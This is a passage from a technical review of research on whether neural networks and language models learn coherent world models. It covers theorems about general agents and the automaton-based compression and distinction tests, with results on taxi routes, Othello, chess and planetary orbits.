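If the doctor switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.8$. If we repeat the experiment with untreated patients in ward A and the doctor switches at about 0.83, then $p$ is 0.6 for them. (If $p$ were below one half, we would need a ward of healthy patients instead of ward B.) From the doctor's decisions alone, we can infer that the drug raises the recovery rate from 60% to 80%. The general proof repeats this procedure for one variable after another while holding the others fixed.

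### New goals in the same environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent whose environment stays the same while its goals change. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. They define a world model as an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of these probabilities, so it has to represent how the state changes and not just what the state is.

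A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. The agent counts as general if, for every goal of up to $n$ sub-goals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices determine the transition probabilities to within

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

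For a true probability of 0.7 and $\delta = 0.1$, this bound allows an error of up to 0.22 when $n$ is 11, but less than 0.05 when $n$ is 201. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model.

The proof again uses a switch between two options. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. Its goal is to push the door 100 times and have it open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. "More than $r$" is the better bet when $r$ is small, and "at most $r$" is better when $r$ is large. An optimal robot switches at $r = 70$, the median number of openings, so an observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7. A less reliable robot might switch too early or too late, which is why the error depends on $\delta$. The proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of these either-or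 goals.

The result doesn't extend to agents that are good only at goals one step away. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at these while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

They also tried the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee worthless. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. That is encouraging for imperfect agents, but the environment was tiny and the agents had learned from random exploration of it.

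### The missing step from training to robustness

Both theorems imply that an agent which handles all the shifts, or all the goals, must have an accurate model, but not that training produces such an agent. A classifier that can't recognize a cow on a beach doesn't meet the conditions. Critics of language models can also cite the theorems, because they imply that a network without an accurate model must fail at some of the goals.

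Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limit, writing that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model but isn't sufficient for learning one. Sometimes the data make learning one impossible. Hospital records might show that treated patients recover more often, either because the drug works or because doctors gave it to patients who were already improving. If both explanations fit the records equally well, more records of the same kind won't show which is right, but the two explanations predict different recovery rates in a ward where everyone gets the drug.

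Richens and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that an agent has to learn an implicit world model to do well across varied training tasks, and that this model could then help the agent with tasks it never trained on. This gives some theoretical support to the objection about varied data. But their argument assumes that training succeeds on the tasks that require a model, and premises 2 and 3 give reason to doubt this when a shortcut is available.

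Success at many goals doesn't guarantee robustness to changed conditions either. If the state consists of two variables, an agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing whether one directly influences the other at the same moment. But it would need to know this if someone changed the environment by holding one of them at a fixed value. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

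The 2025 theorem also doesn't establish how an agent stores its model. The recovery procedure uses only the agent's choices, so a lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would pass, just as the tic-tac-toe table passed every test of its answers. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Narrower skills, smaller models

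Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends these results to agents that may act partly at random and see only part of the state. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, but the proof only covers agents that succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The choices of an agent that randomises also give a less accurate estimate of what it has learned.

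How much an agent must know depends on what it has to do. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much we learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ ways to assign one action to each state. If every environment is equally likely beforehand, each assignment is optimal in an equal share of them, because relabelling the actions turns one assignment into another. Finding out which one is optimal therefore provides exactly

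$$\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m \text{ bits.}$$

With 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that picks one action for each state takes about 46 bits to specify, while a complete model of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can thus be perfect at one task and contain very little information about the world, as a defender of the shortcut argument would expect.

Partial knowledge can also be more useful than an attempt at a complete model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent that can carry out a set of instructions must have a predictive model of the parts of the world that matter for those instructions. They also used a language model to predict the results of actions in simulated tasks with a robot arm and blocks. Planning worked better when the model made predictions only for actions likely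 to achieve their purpose, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, than when it was used as a full world model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to addressing coherence. Its agents need to do well only on average, and they see only part of the state, so they have to remember what has happened. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but some event has a probability of at least 90% after one and at most 10% after the other. An agent with the same memory after both histories has to bet the same way, so it will be badly wrong in one case.

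Let $q$ be how often a randomly drawn pair of histories and a randomly drawn bet are of this kind, and let the two probabilities be at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ and at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$. The average regret $\bar\delta$, which is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses, then satisfies

$$\bar\delta \;\geq\; \frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.4. If $q$ is 10%, the agent loses at least 4.4% of the achievable success. An agent that loses less must be confusing such histories less often.

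This guarantees only one part of coherence, that the agent tells different states apart, and only when the bets test the difference. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states when its goals never require it to. The bound also doesn't require an agent to treat histories alike when they lead to the same state. In tic-tac-toe, an agent could keep a separate memory for each order of moves that leads to the same board and still win every bet. Nayebi rules this out only by also assuming that the agent's memory contains no unnecessary distinctions, which the training loss doesn't guarantee.

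## Testing coherence through behaviour

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests for two of the requirements for coherence that need only a model's outputs. The model must treat inputs alike when they lead to the same state, and it must tell different states apart. The tests apply to any domain that a finite automaton can describe.

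### Recovering an automaton

A finite automaton, such as the light switch discussed earlier, has finitely many states and inputs, one start state, and a fixed rule for how each input changes the state. If an input is illegal in the current state, the automaton moves to a reject state and stays there.

Suppose a counter stands on a line of positions numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and the possible moves are left, right and stay. "Left" is illegal at position 1 and "right" at position 5. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same three next moves, so a list of legal next moves doesn't distinguish them. But of the two, only position 3 allows "left, left", because from position 2 the first "left" moves the counter to position 1, where another "left" is illegal.

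Write $L^W(q)$ for the set of move sequences that are legal from state $q$ of the automaton $W$, and $L^m(s)$ for the set of sequences that a model $m$ can generate after it has seen the sequence $s$. The model recovers the automaton if, for every state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads to $q$,

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q).$$

Language models give almost every token at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as possible only if its probability exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, usually 1%.

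"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a model recovers the automaton exactly if it always allows every legal next move and no others. The usual test checks only whether the model's top prediction is legal, and a model can score almost perfectly on it without any information about the state. The proof therefore doesn't justify relying on that test.

One example is cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model could always give each column a probability of 1/7, regardless of previous moves. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, only about 0.7% of the possible states have a full column, so in more than 99% of states, every move this model suggests is legal.

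### Compression and distinction

The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two different states of a minimal automaton, some sequence is legal from one but not from the other. That sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues show a pair of Connect-4 boards for which the shortest such sequence has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

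They therefore test models at what they call the Myhill–Nerode boundary. For two states, this boundary contains the move sequences that are legal from one state and become illegal from the other only at the last move. On the line, the boundary between positions 3 and 2 includes "left, left" and "left, stay, left".

**Sequence compression** tests the model on pairs of histories that lead to the same state. If the counter starts at position 1, "right, stay" and "stay, right" both take it to position 2, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. If it allows "right, right" after only one of them, it fails on this pair. The score is the average share of pairs that the model passes.

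**Sequence distinction** uses histories that lead to different states. "Right, right" leads to position 3 and "right, stay" to position 2, so the model should allow "left, left" only after "right, right". Let $B_W$ be the true boundary and $B_m$ the boundary that the model's outputs imply. Let $D_W$ and $D_m$ be all the sequences, minimal or not, that the automaton and the model allow after one history but not the other. Then

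$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap D_m|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D_W|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

A model has to do well on both tests. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board gets a perfect compression score, because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is 0.

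### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence lists the origin, the destination and the direction of each move, followed by an end marker. A state is the current intersection paired with the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

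The routes came from three datasets. Two connected the endpoints of real taxi rides from early 2014, one by the shortest path and the other by the shortest path after every street was lengthened by a random amount to imitate traffic. The third consisted of random walks on the map.

| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|--|--|--|--|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
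| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top prediction is a legal turn | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

These networks navigate well by ordinary standards. For new pairs of endpoints, 96–99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But when two routes reached the same intersection and had the same destination, that network usually allowed different continuations after each.

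The random-walk network told different states apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half the states. These failures appeared only over several moves, and its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared single next moves.

They also drew the street map that each network's routes imply. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and uses the real streets for as long as a route is legal. When a route includes an illegal move, the algorithm adds the false street that lets the route continue legally for longest. For the random-walk network, the resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that leave an intersection heading east, and streets that would have to pass over others.

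A network with a perfect map might produce such a drawing if it sometimes output a wrong direction. To check this, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed one direction at random in a fifth of them, the same share as were invalid among the network's own routes. The map they reconstructed from these altered routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional wrong directions don't explain the drawing made from the network's routes.

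However, this control doesn't cover errors in tracking position. After a label is changed, the rest of the route still continues from the correct intersection, so one short false street is usually enough to explain the change. A network that failed to track its position would produce stranger errors, even if its map were perfect.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues tested whether incoherence matters in practice by replacing some of the networks' moves with other legal ones and checking whether the routes were still valid. A path to the destination always remained after each replacement. In the "adversarial" version, the replacement was the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

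| Share of moves replaced | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|--|--|--|--|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1%, random | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10%, random | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 75%, random | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| 1%, adversarial | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| 75%, adversarial | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The shortest-path routes in the training set average about 38 moves. If 1% of moves are replaced, about 32% of routes of that length contain at least one detour. Validity fell by 33 points in the adversarial version, so a single detour seems to have been enough to invalidate most routes that contained one.

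This is a familiar kind of shortcut learning. The shortest-path network's training data included no drivers who had gone the wrong way, so training did not penalise the network for depending on the whole route instead of the current position. A driver with a map would need to know only their position and destination.

### Othello games and seating puzzles

Training data also made a large difference in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks from an earlier study, one trained on tournament games and the other on synthetic games. The two performed similarly on ordinary tests, including probes for the board. On the compression test, the synthetic-game network scored 0.98 and the tournament network scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's moves, the synthetic-game network completed 97% of its games without an illegal move, while the tournament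 network completed 5%.

The compression score of 0.00 probably exaggerates the problem. The order of moves in a tournament game is evidence about who is playing. If players who like one opening also like certain later moves, a good predictor should give those moves different probabilities after two openings that reach the same board. If a move had a probability of 2% after one opening and 0.8% after the other, it would count as a disagreement. But differences in style can't explain illegal moves, so the results with detours are stronger evidence that the tournament network had not learned the rules.

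Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that fit the statements so far. Two different lists of statements can allow the same arrangements, and a coherent model should then give the same answer for both when asked whether a further statement is possible.

| Model | Puzzles solved when the statements fix every seat | Compression | Distinction recall |
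|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle with one possible arrangement, but often contradicted itself when two descriptions left the same possibilities open. The second task measures something different, and it is also harder, because it requires keeping track of several arrangements instead of finding one. Still, the models could reason in writing before each answer, and there are only six ways to seat three people.

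The test used language models from 2024, and there seems to be no published repeat on current ones. The nearest later evidence is *RiddleBench* (2025), which measured accuracy. It found that all the models it tested struggled with seating puzzles, often placing the first few people correctly and then breaking an early condition when they placed someone else. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 69% of the whole benchmark. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so its scores are a poor guide to how they would do.

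### What the compression score depends on

The threshold $\epsilon$ has a large effect. These are the results for the random-walk taxi network, from a smaller sample than the main results:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|--|--|--|--|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the network allows nearly any continuation of any history, so it passes the compression test but no longer distinguishes states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. They are right if coherence has to be perfect, but at 0.01% the random-walk network looks much better than its headline score of 0.50 suggests. Changing the threshold doesn't help the networks trained on shortest paths, whose distinction recall never exceeded 0.34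 at these settings.

Compression is also scored as all-or-nothing. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after one route, and the pair failed if the network rejected any of them after the other. For the seating puzzles, they used five statements per state. If GPT-4's disagreements were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that it gave matching verdicts about 73% of the time, since $0.73^5 \approx 0.21$. Guessing would give matching verdicts 50% of the time.

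This objection is weaker for the shortest-path taxi network, which scored 0.14 with 10 sampled continuations, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. If every pair of routes had the same small chance of disagreement per continuation, a score of 0.14 with 10 would fall to about 0.003 with 30. Most of the failing pairs must therefore have disagreed early and on many continuations, rather than on just one of the thirty.

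Compression scores also depend on the length of the continuations. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) kept pairs of routes fixed and moved the destination further away. The random-walk network's compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although its internal activity still encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases. In another sample, the researchers found the correct intersection encoded after both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the compression test.

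They argue that the network has an accurate map but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. They identified a pattern of activity for each intersection. When they inserted one of these patterns and supplied a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. But the patterns overlap, so when the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can be stronger. The network may then choose a turn that would be legal only at that other intersection.

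This happened most when the network had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These cases made up 5.4% of situations in the map-drawing test but only 0.1% in training. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely. Vafa and colleagues did get similar maps when they drew the endpoints from the training distribution, but they used 50,000 routes instead of 6,400, so rarer errors may have been enough to produce those maps.

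This is good evidence that the strange map doesn't show what the random-walk network has stored. The compression result still stands, because the network did behave differently after two routes to the same state. Something in its activity besides the position must have differed and affected later moves. A network can store a coherent map and still use it incoherently. Beckmann and colleagues studied only the random-walk network in this way. The networks trained on shortest paths also failed to tell states apart, and their maps may be much worse.

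### Training a network to predict its own next state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens. A recurrent network carries forward only a fixed-size state, which must contain any earlier information it will need later. A transformer can access the whole history at every step, so next-token training creates no pressure to summarise it.

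On the five-position line, a transformer at position 2 or 3 needs to represent only that all three moves are legal. If the next move is "left", it can reread the full list of moves to work out whether another "left" is possible, so it never has to store the position.

Next-latent prediction adds a reason to store it. Let $h_t$ be the activity in the transformer's last layer after $t$ tokens, and $x_{t+1}$ the next token. A small second network learns to predict the transformer's next activity from these two alone:

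$$\hat h_{t+1} = p_\psi(h_t,\, x_{t+1})$$

Another "left" is legal after a "left" from position 3 but not after one from position 2, so the next activity must differ between the two cases. The small network doesn't receive the earlier moves, so it can predict correctly in both cases only if $h_t$ already distinguishes position 2 from position 3.

The full objective adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

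$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_h\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{next activity}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next activity}}$ measures how far the predicted activity is from the real one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ compares the token probabilities that the two activities produce. Training treats the real next activity as a fixed target, because otherwise the transformer could make prediction easy by producing nearly the same activity for every input. After training, the transformer works without the small network.

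Teoh and colleagues prove that if the network predicts both the next token and the next activity perfectly, $h_t$ contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. This is because $h_t$ would be enough to generate the rest of the sequence, by alternately predicting a token and updating the activity. But an $h_t$ that recorded the entire history would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network distinguishes states, but not that it treats equivalent histories alike. Any pressure to compress must come from something else, such as the limited size of $h_t$.

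They tested the method on the random-walk taxi data, alongside two methods that predict several future tokens:

| Training objective | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours | Effective dimensions of the activity |
|--|--|--|--|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% | 160 |
| Several tokens, predicted separately | 0.64 | 95% | 58 |
| Several tokens, predicted jointly | 0.32 | 87% | 216 |
| Next token and next activity | 0.71 | 95% | 53 |

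Ordinary next-token training scored 0.65 in the study by Teoh and colleagues, compared with 0.50 in the original study. They trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Longer training may not be the only cause of the difference, because their network also had 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and they limited the test to endpoints at most 50 moves apart, while the original allowed nearly 100. Beckmann and colleagues found that distance strongly affects compression, so the shorter routes could account for part of the increase.

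In the table, compression improves modestly, from 0.65 to 0.71. Performance under detours improves more, but predicting several tokens separately also achieved that gain, without improving compression. A network can apparently become much better at recovering from detours without treating equivalent histories more alike.

The small network sometimes learned a better rule than the transformer used to train it. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track how five objects had been rearranged, using sequences of 12 steps. The transformer failed on longer sequences, but the small network, which updated the state one step at a time, was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 steps.

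More training doesn't help when the routes lack variety. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest-path taxi data for 30 passes. With ordinary training, compression was 0.108, almost the same as in the original study. Their method, which predicts eight tokens ahead and matches the network's predicted activity to its later activity, raised it only to 0.143. When detours replaced 1% of moves, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%.

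Zhong and colleagues also found that training a model to predict several tokens ahead can make it represent histories that share a future more similarly, even when their next moves should differ. They trained a tiny model on the paths A→C→E and B→D→E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurs in the data. In larger networks trained on artificial street maps, the probability of such illegal shortcuts rose about sixfold, though it stayed near one in ten thousand.

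### Chess and conversations

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the probability threshold ad hoc and instead use an adversary, which plays legal chess moves to try to force the network into an illegal reply. A network is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence. This test requires only a way to check which moves are legal, so it also works in domains that no finite automaton can describe.

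One study trained 24 networks on random chess games or on games played by people and chess engines. Those trained on the larger random, engine and human datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games, but all 24 could be made to choose illegal moves. The most effective adversary looked one move ahead and picked the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a network trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games, it induced an illegal move in 97% of games. Playing the move that the network rated least likely, as in the adversarial taxi detours, generally worked about as well as playing at random. Surviving detours is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rules.

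A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much sounder, since the same adversary beat it in only about 39% of games that began with openings from its training data. But the adversary won 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves, so the network's apparent soundness depended partly on familiar positions, as with the Othello network trained on tournament games. Because 86% is still below 97%, these chess results don't support a general rule that networks learn the rules better from random data.

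Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training. The moves available to the pieces in a given position don't depend on how long the game has lasted, so passing that limit shouldn't affect a network that chooses its moves from the position alone.

This test is all-or-nothing too, since one illegal move in a long game counts as a defeat. It also covers only part of coherence, because a network that always plays legal moves could still choose different moves after two histories that lead to the same position.

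Ordinary language has no complete list of states or legal continuations, so researchers have to test consistency in other ways, such as checking transfer to new tasks or making small changes to a text. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to conversations and asked models yes-or-no questions about them. In one conversation, they changed the answer to whether Noah had left oranges in the garage from "he didn't" to "he did". A model counted as robustly accurate only if it answered correctly for the original conversation and all its altered versions.

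For the conversations that the researchers altered by hand, GPT-3.5 answered about 71% of questions correctly on both the original and altered versions, but its robust accuracy was 43%. The best of the ten models, all small or old by the standards of 2026, reached 49%. A failure here is also harder to interpret than one on the taxi map, because the model may have tracked the oranges correctly but misinterpreted what a speaker implied.

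## Testing coherence through transfer to new tasks

Someone who knows a city well can give directions and, after hearing the parking zones of a few streets, can also guess the zones of the streets nearby. The compression and distinction tests examine a network only on its original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead gave networks a few examples of a new task and looked at how they filled in the rest.

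### The inductive bias probe

A learner with few examples has to guess about all other cases. Its inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. A network that has learned how the five-position line works should prefer rules that depend only on the counter's position. Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes described earlier, it doesn't use the network's internal activity.

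For the line, they randomly label each position 0 or 1. They then label 100 move histories by the position each leads to, fine-tune a copy of the network on them, and record its predictions for other histories. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, each time starting from the same pre-trained network. If no labelled history leads to position 5, either label for position 5 is acceptable, so accuracy would be the wrong measure.

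Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that history $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the network's answer after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores, for respecting and distinguishing states, are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big],$$
$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big].$$

Suppose there are four tasks and three histories. "Right, stay" and "stay, right" lead to position 2, and "right, right" leads to position 3. Three networks might give these answers to the four tasks:

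| Network | Right, stay | Stay, right | Right, right | R-IB | D-IB |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Uses the position | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Splits position 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Merges positions 2 and 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Even the first network gets a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labels for two positions match half the time. Vafa and colleagues report both scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

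### Results on the line and in Othello

They tested five kinds of network on the line and on Othello. In Othello, players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a row of the opponent's tiles, which then change colour. After pre-training on next-move prediction, all five networks made top predictions that were legal every time on the line and over 99% of the time in Othello. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a network fine-tuned from random weights and the second is for a pre-trained one. The last column gives accuracy at a more natural task, reporting which colour has more tiles.

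| Network | Line, R-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB | Majority colour |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 | 75.5% → 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 | 78.6% → 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 | 75.4% → 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 | 81.6% → 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 | 82.1% → 97.0% |

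On the line task, pre-training made every network more consistent, but the transformer gained the least and ended with the lowest score. The other four are recurrent networks or close relatives, which carry forward a fixed-size state. Scores were high for lines with two positions and fell as the line grew to five. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, which compares the line to a frog jumping between lily pads, also reports that the networks' ability declined quickly as the examples became more complex.

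Pre-training barely changed the transformer's same-state score on Othello, which went from 0.708 to 0.703, but it raised a transformer's accuracy on the majority task by 20 points. This is probably because small errors matter less in the majority task. A network can find the majority colour by adding up what it encodes about each square, and small errors rarely change the result. The same-state test uses random labels, which have no such regular relation to the squares, so any trace of the order of moves can change the answer. If so, pre-training made facts about the board easier to use but did not stop the order of moves from affecting the transformer's predictions.

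Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better scores transfer better, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with performance on the majority task and two similar ones. But they give these correlations without signs, and the scores in their tables show the opposite. Across the ten networks, a higher value of their summary ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), goes with lower accuracy on all three tasks, with a correlation of about −0.96 on one. Much of this negative relationship comes from the RNN without pre-training, which has by far the highest ratio and does badly on all three tasks. The scores may still measure something important about a network, but these results don't establish that they predict useful transfer.

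The Othello scores also come from a narrow sample of 210 openings, which all contain the same ten moves in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose this sample because, in ordinary games, two sequences that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves, so a network could pass the test by comparing which moves were played and ignoring their order.

### Boards with the same legal moves

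If the networks don't group histories by board, they might group them by which moves are legal next. To check, Vafa and colleagues sorted pairs of different Othello boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the other pairs, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves. All five networks showed this pattern, both in Othello and on the line, where positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves.

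They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the true board, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to choose a legal next move.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this to the training signal. Training can improve a transformer's representation of the board at move 20 in three ways. The representation may help to predict move 21, later predictions may use it, or training on other moves may improve the parameters that all moves share. For squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, Rofin and colleagues found that the first effect was indistinguishable from zero but the other two were positive. Linear probes could still decode these squares, though less accurately than the squares that mattered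 for the next move. The network therefore also learns the rest of the board, but less robustly, so the grouping is a matter of degree.

A list of legal next moves can't serve as the state in a world model. Two states, such as positions 2 and 3 on the line, can allow the same moves now but different ones a move later, so a network that kept only the list couldn't update it after a move.

### Planets and the law of gravity

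Planetary orbits are a more demanding test because a single short law covers all of them. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position in each sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 times the Earth-Sun distance.

The transformer learned to predict orbits very well. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. A high $R^2$ is weak evidence of this, because planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would score about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

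In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 tasks whose answers were linear functions of this state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. They compared these copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as input. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

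They then tried a task that physicists care about, predicting the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. The labels contained enough information to predict them well, because an oracle did so by using the two labelled points whose true states were most similar to that of each new point.

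Next, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions gave the correct law every time.

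Vafa and colleagues conclude from this that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but the samples didn't differ in any systematic way that could have called for different laws. Each "galaxy" was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions well, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. This still counts against the claim that the transformer had learned Newton's law, but it isn't evidence that it learned several different laws.

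A fairer complaint is that the transformer could not work out the force from the positions, because a light planet's mass, $m_1$, barely affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can be inferred from their motions. It did no better, and the fitted formula was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

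In a small additional test, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions and 10 force values for each of five orbits. They mostly failed to fill in the remaining force values. The prompt didn't identify the values as forces, and these models are well over a year old.

### A reply from the same orbits

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what had stopped the transformer from learning Newton's law, starting with the bins. Bins 3,000 and 3,001 are next to each other in space, but each is represented by a random list of numbers at the start of training, so the network has to learn from the data that they are close together.

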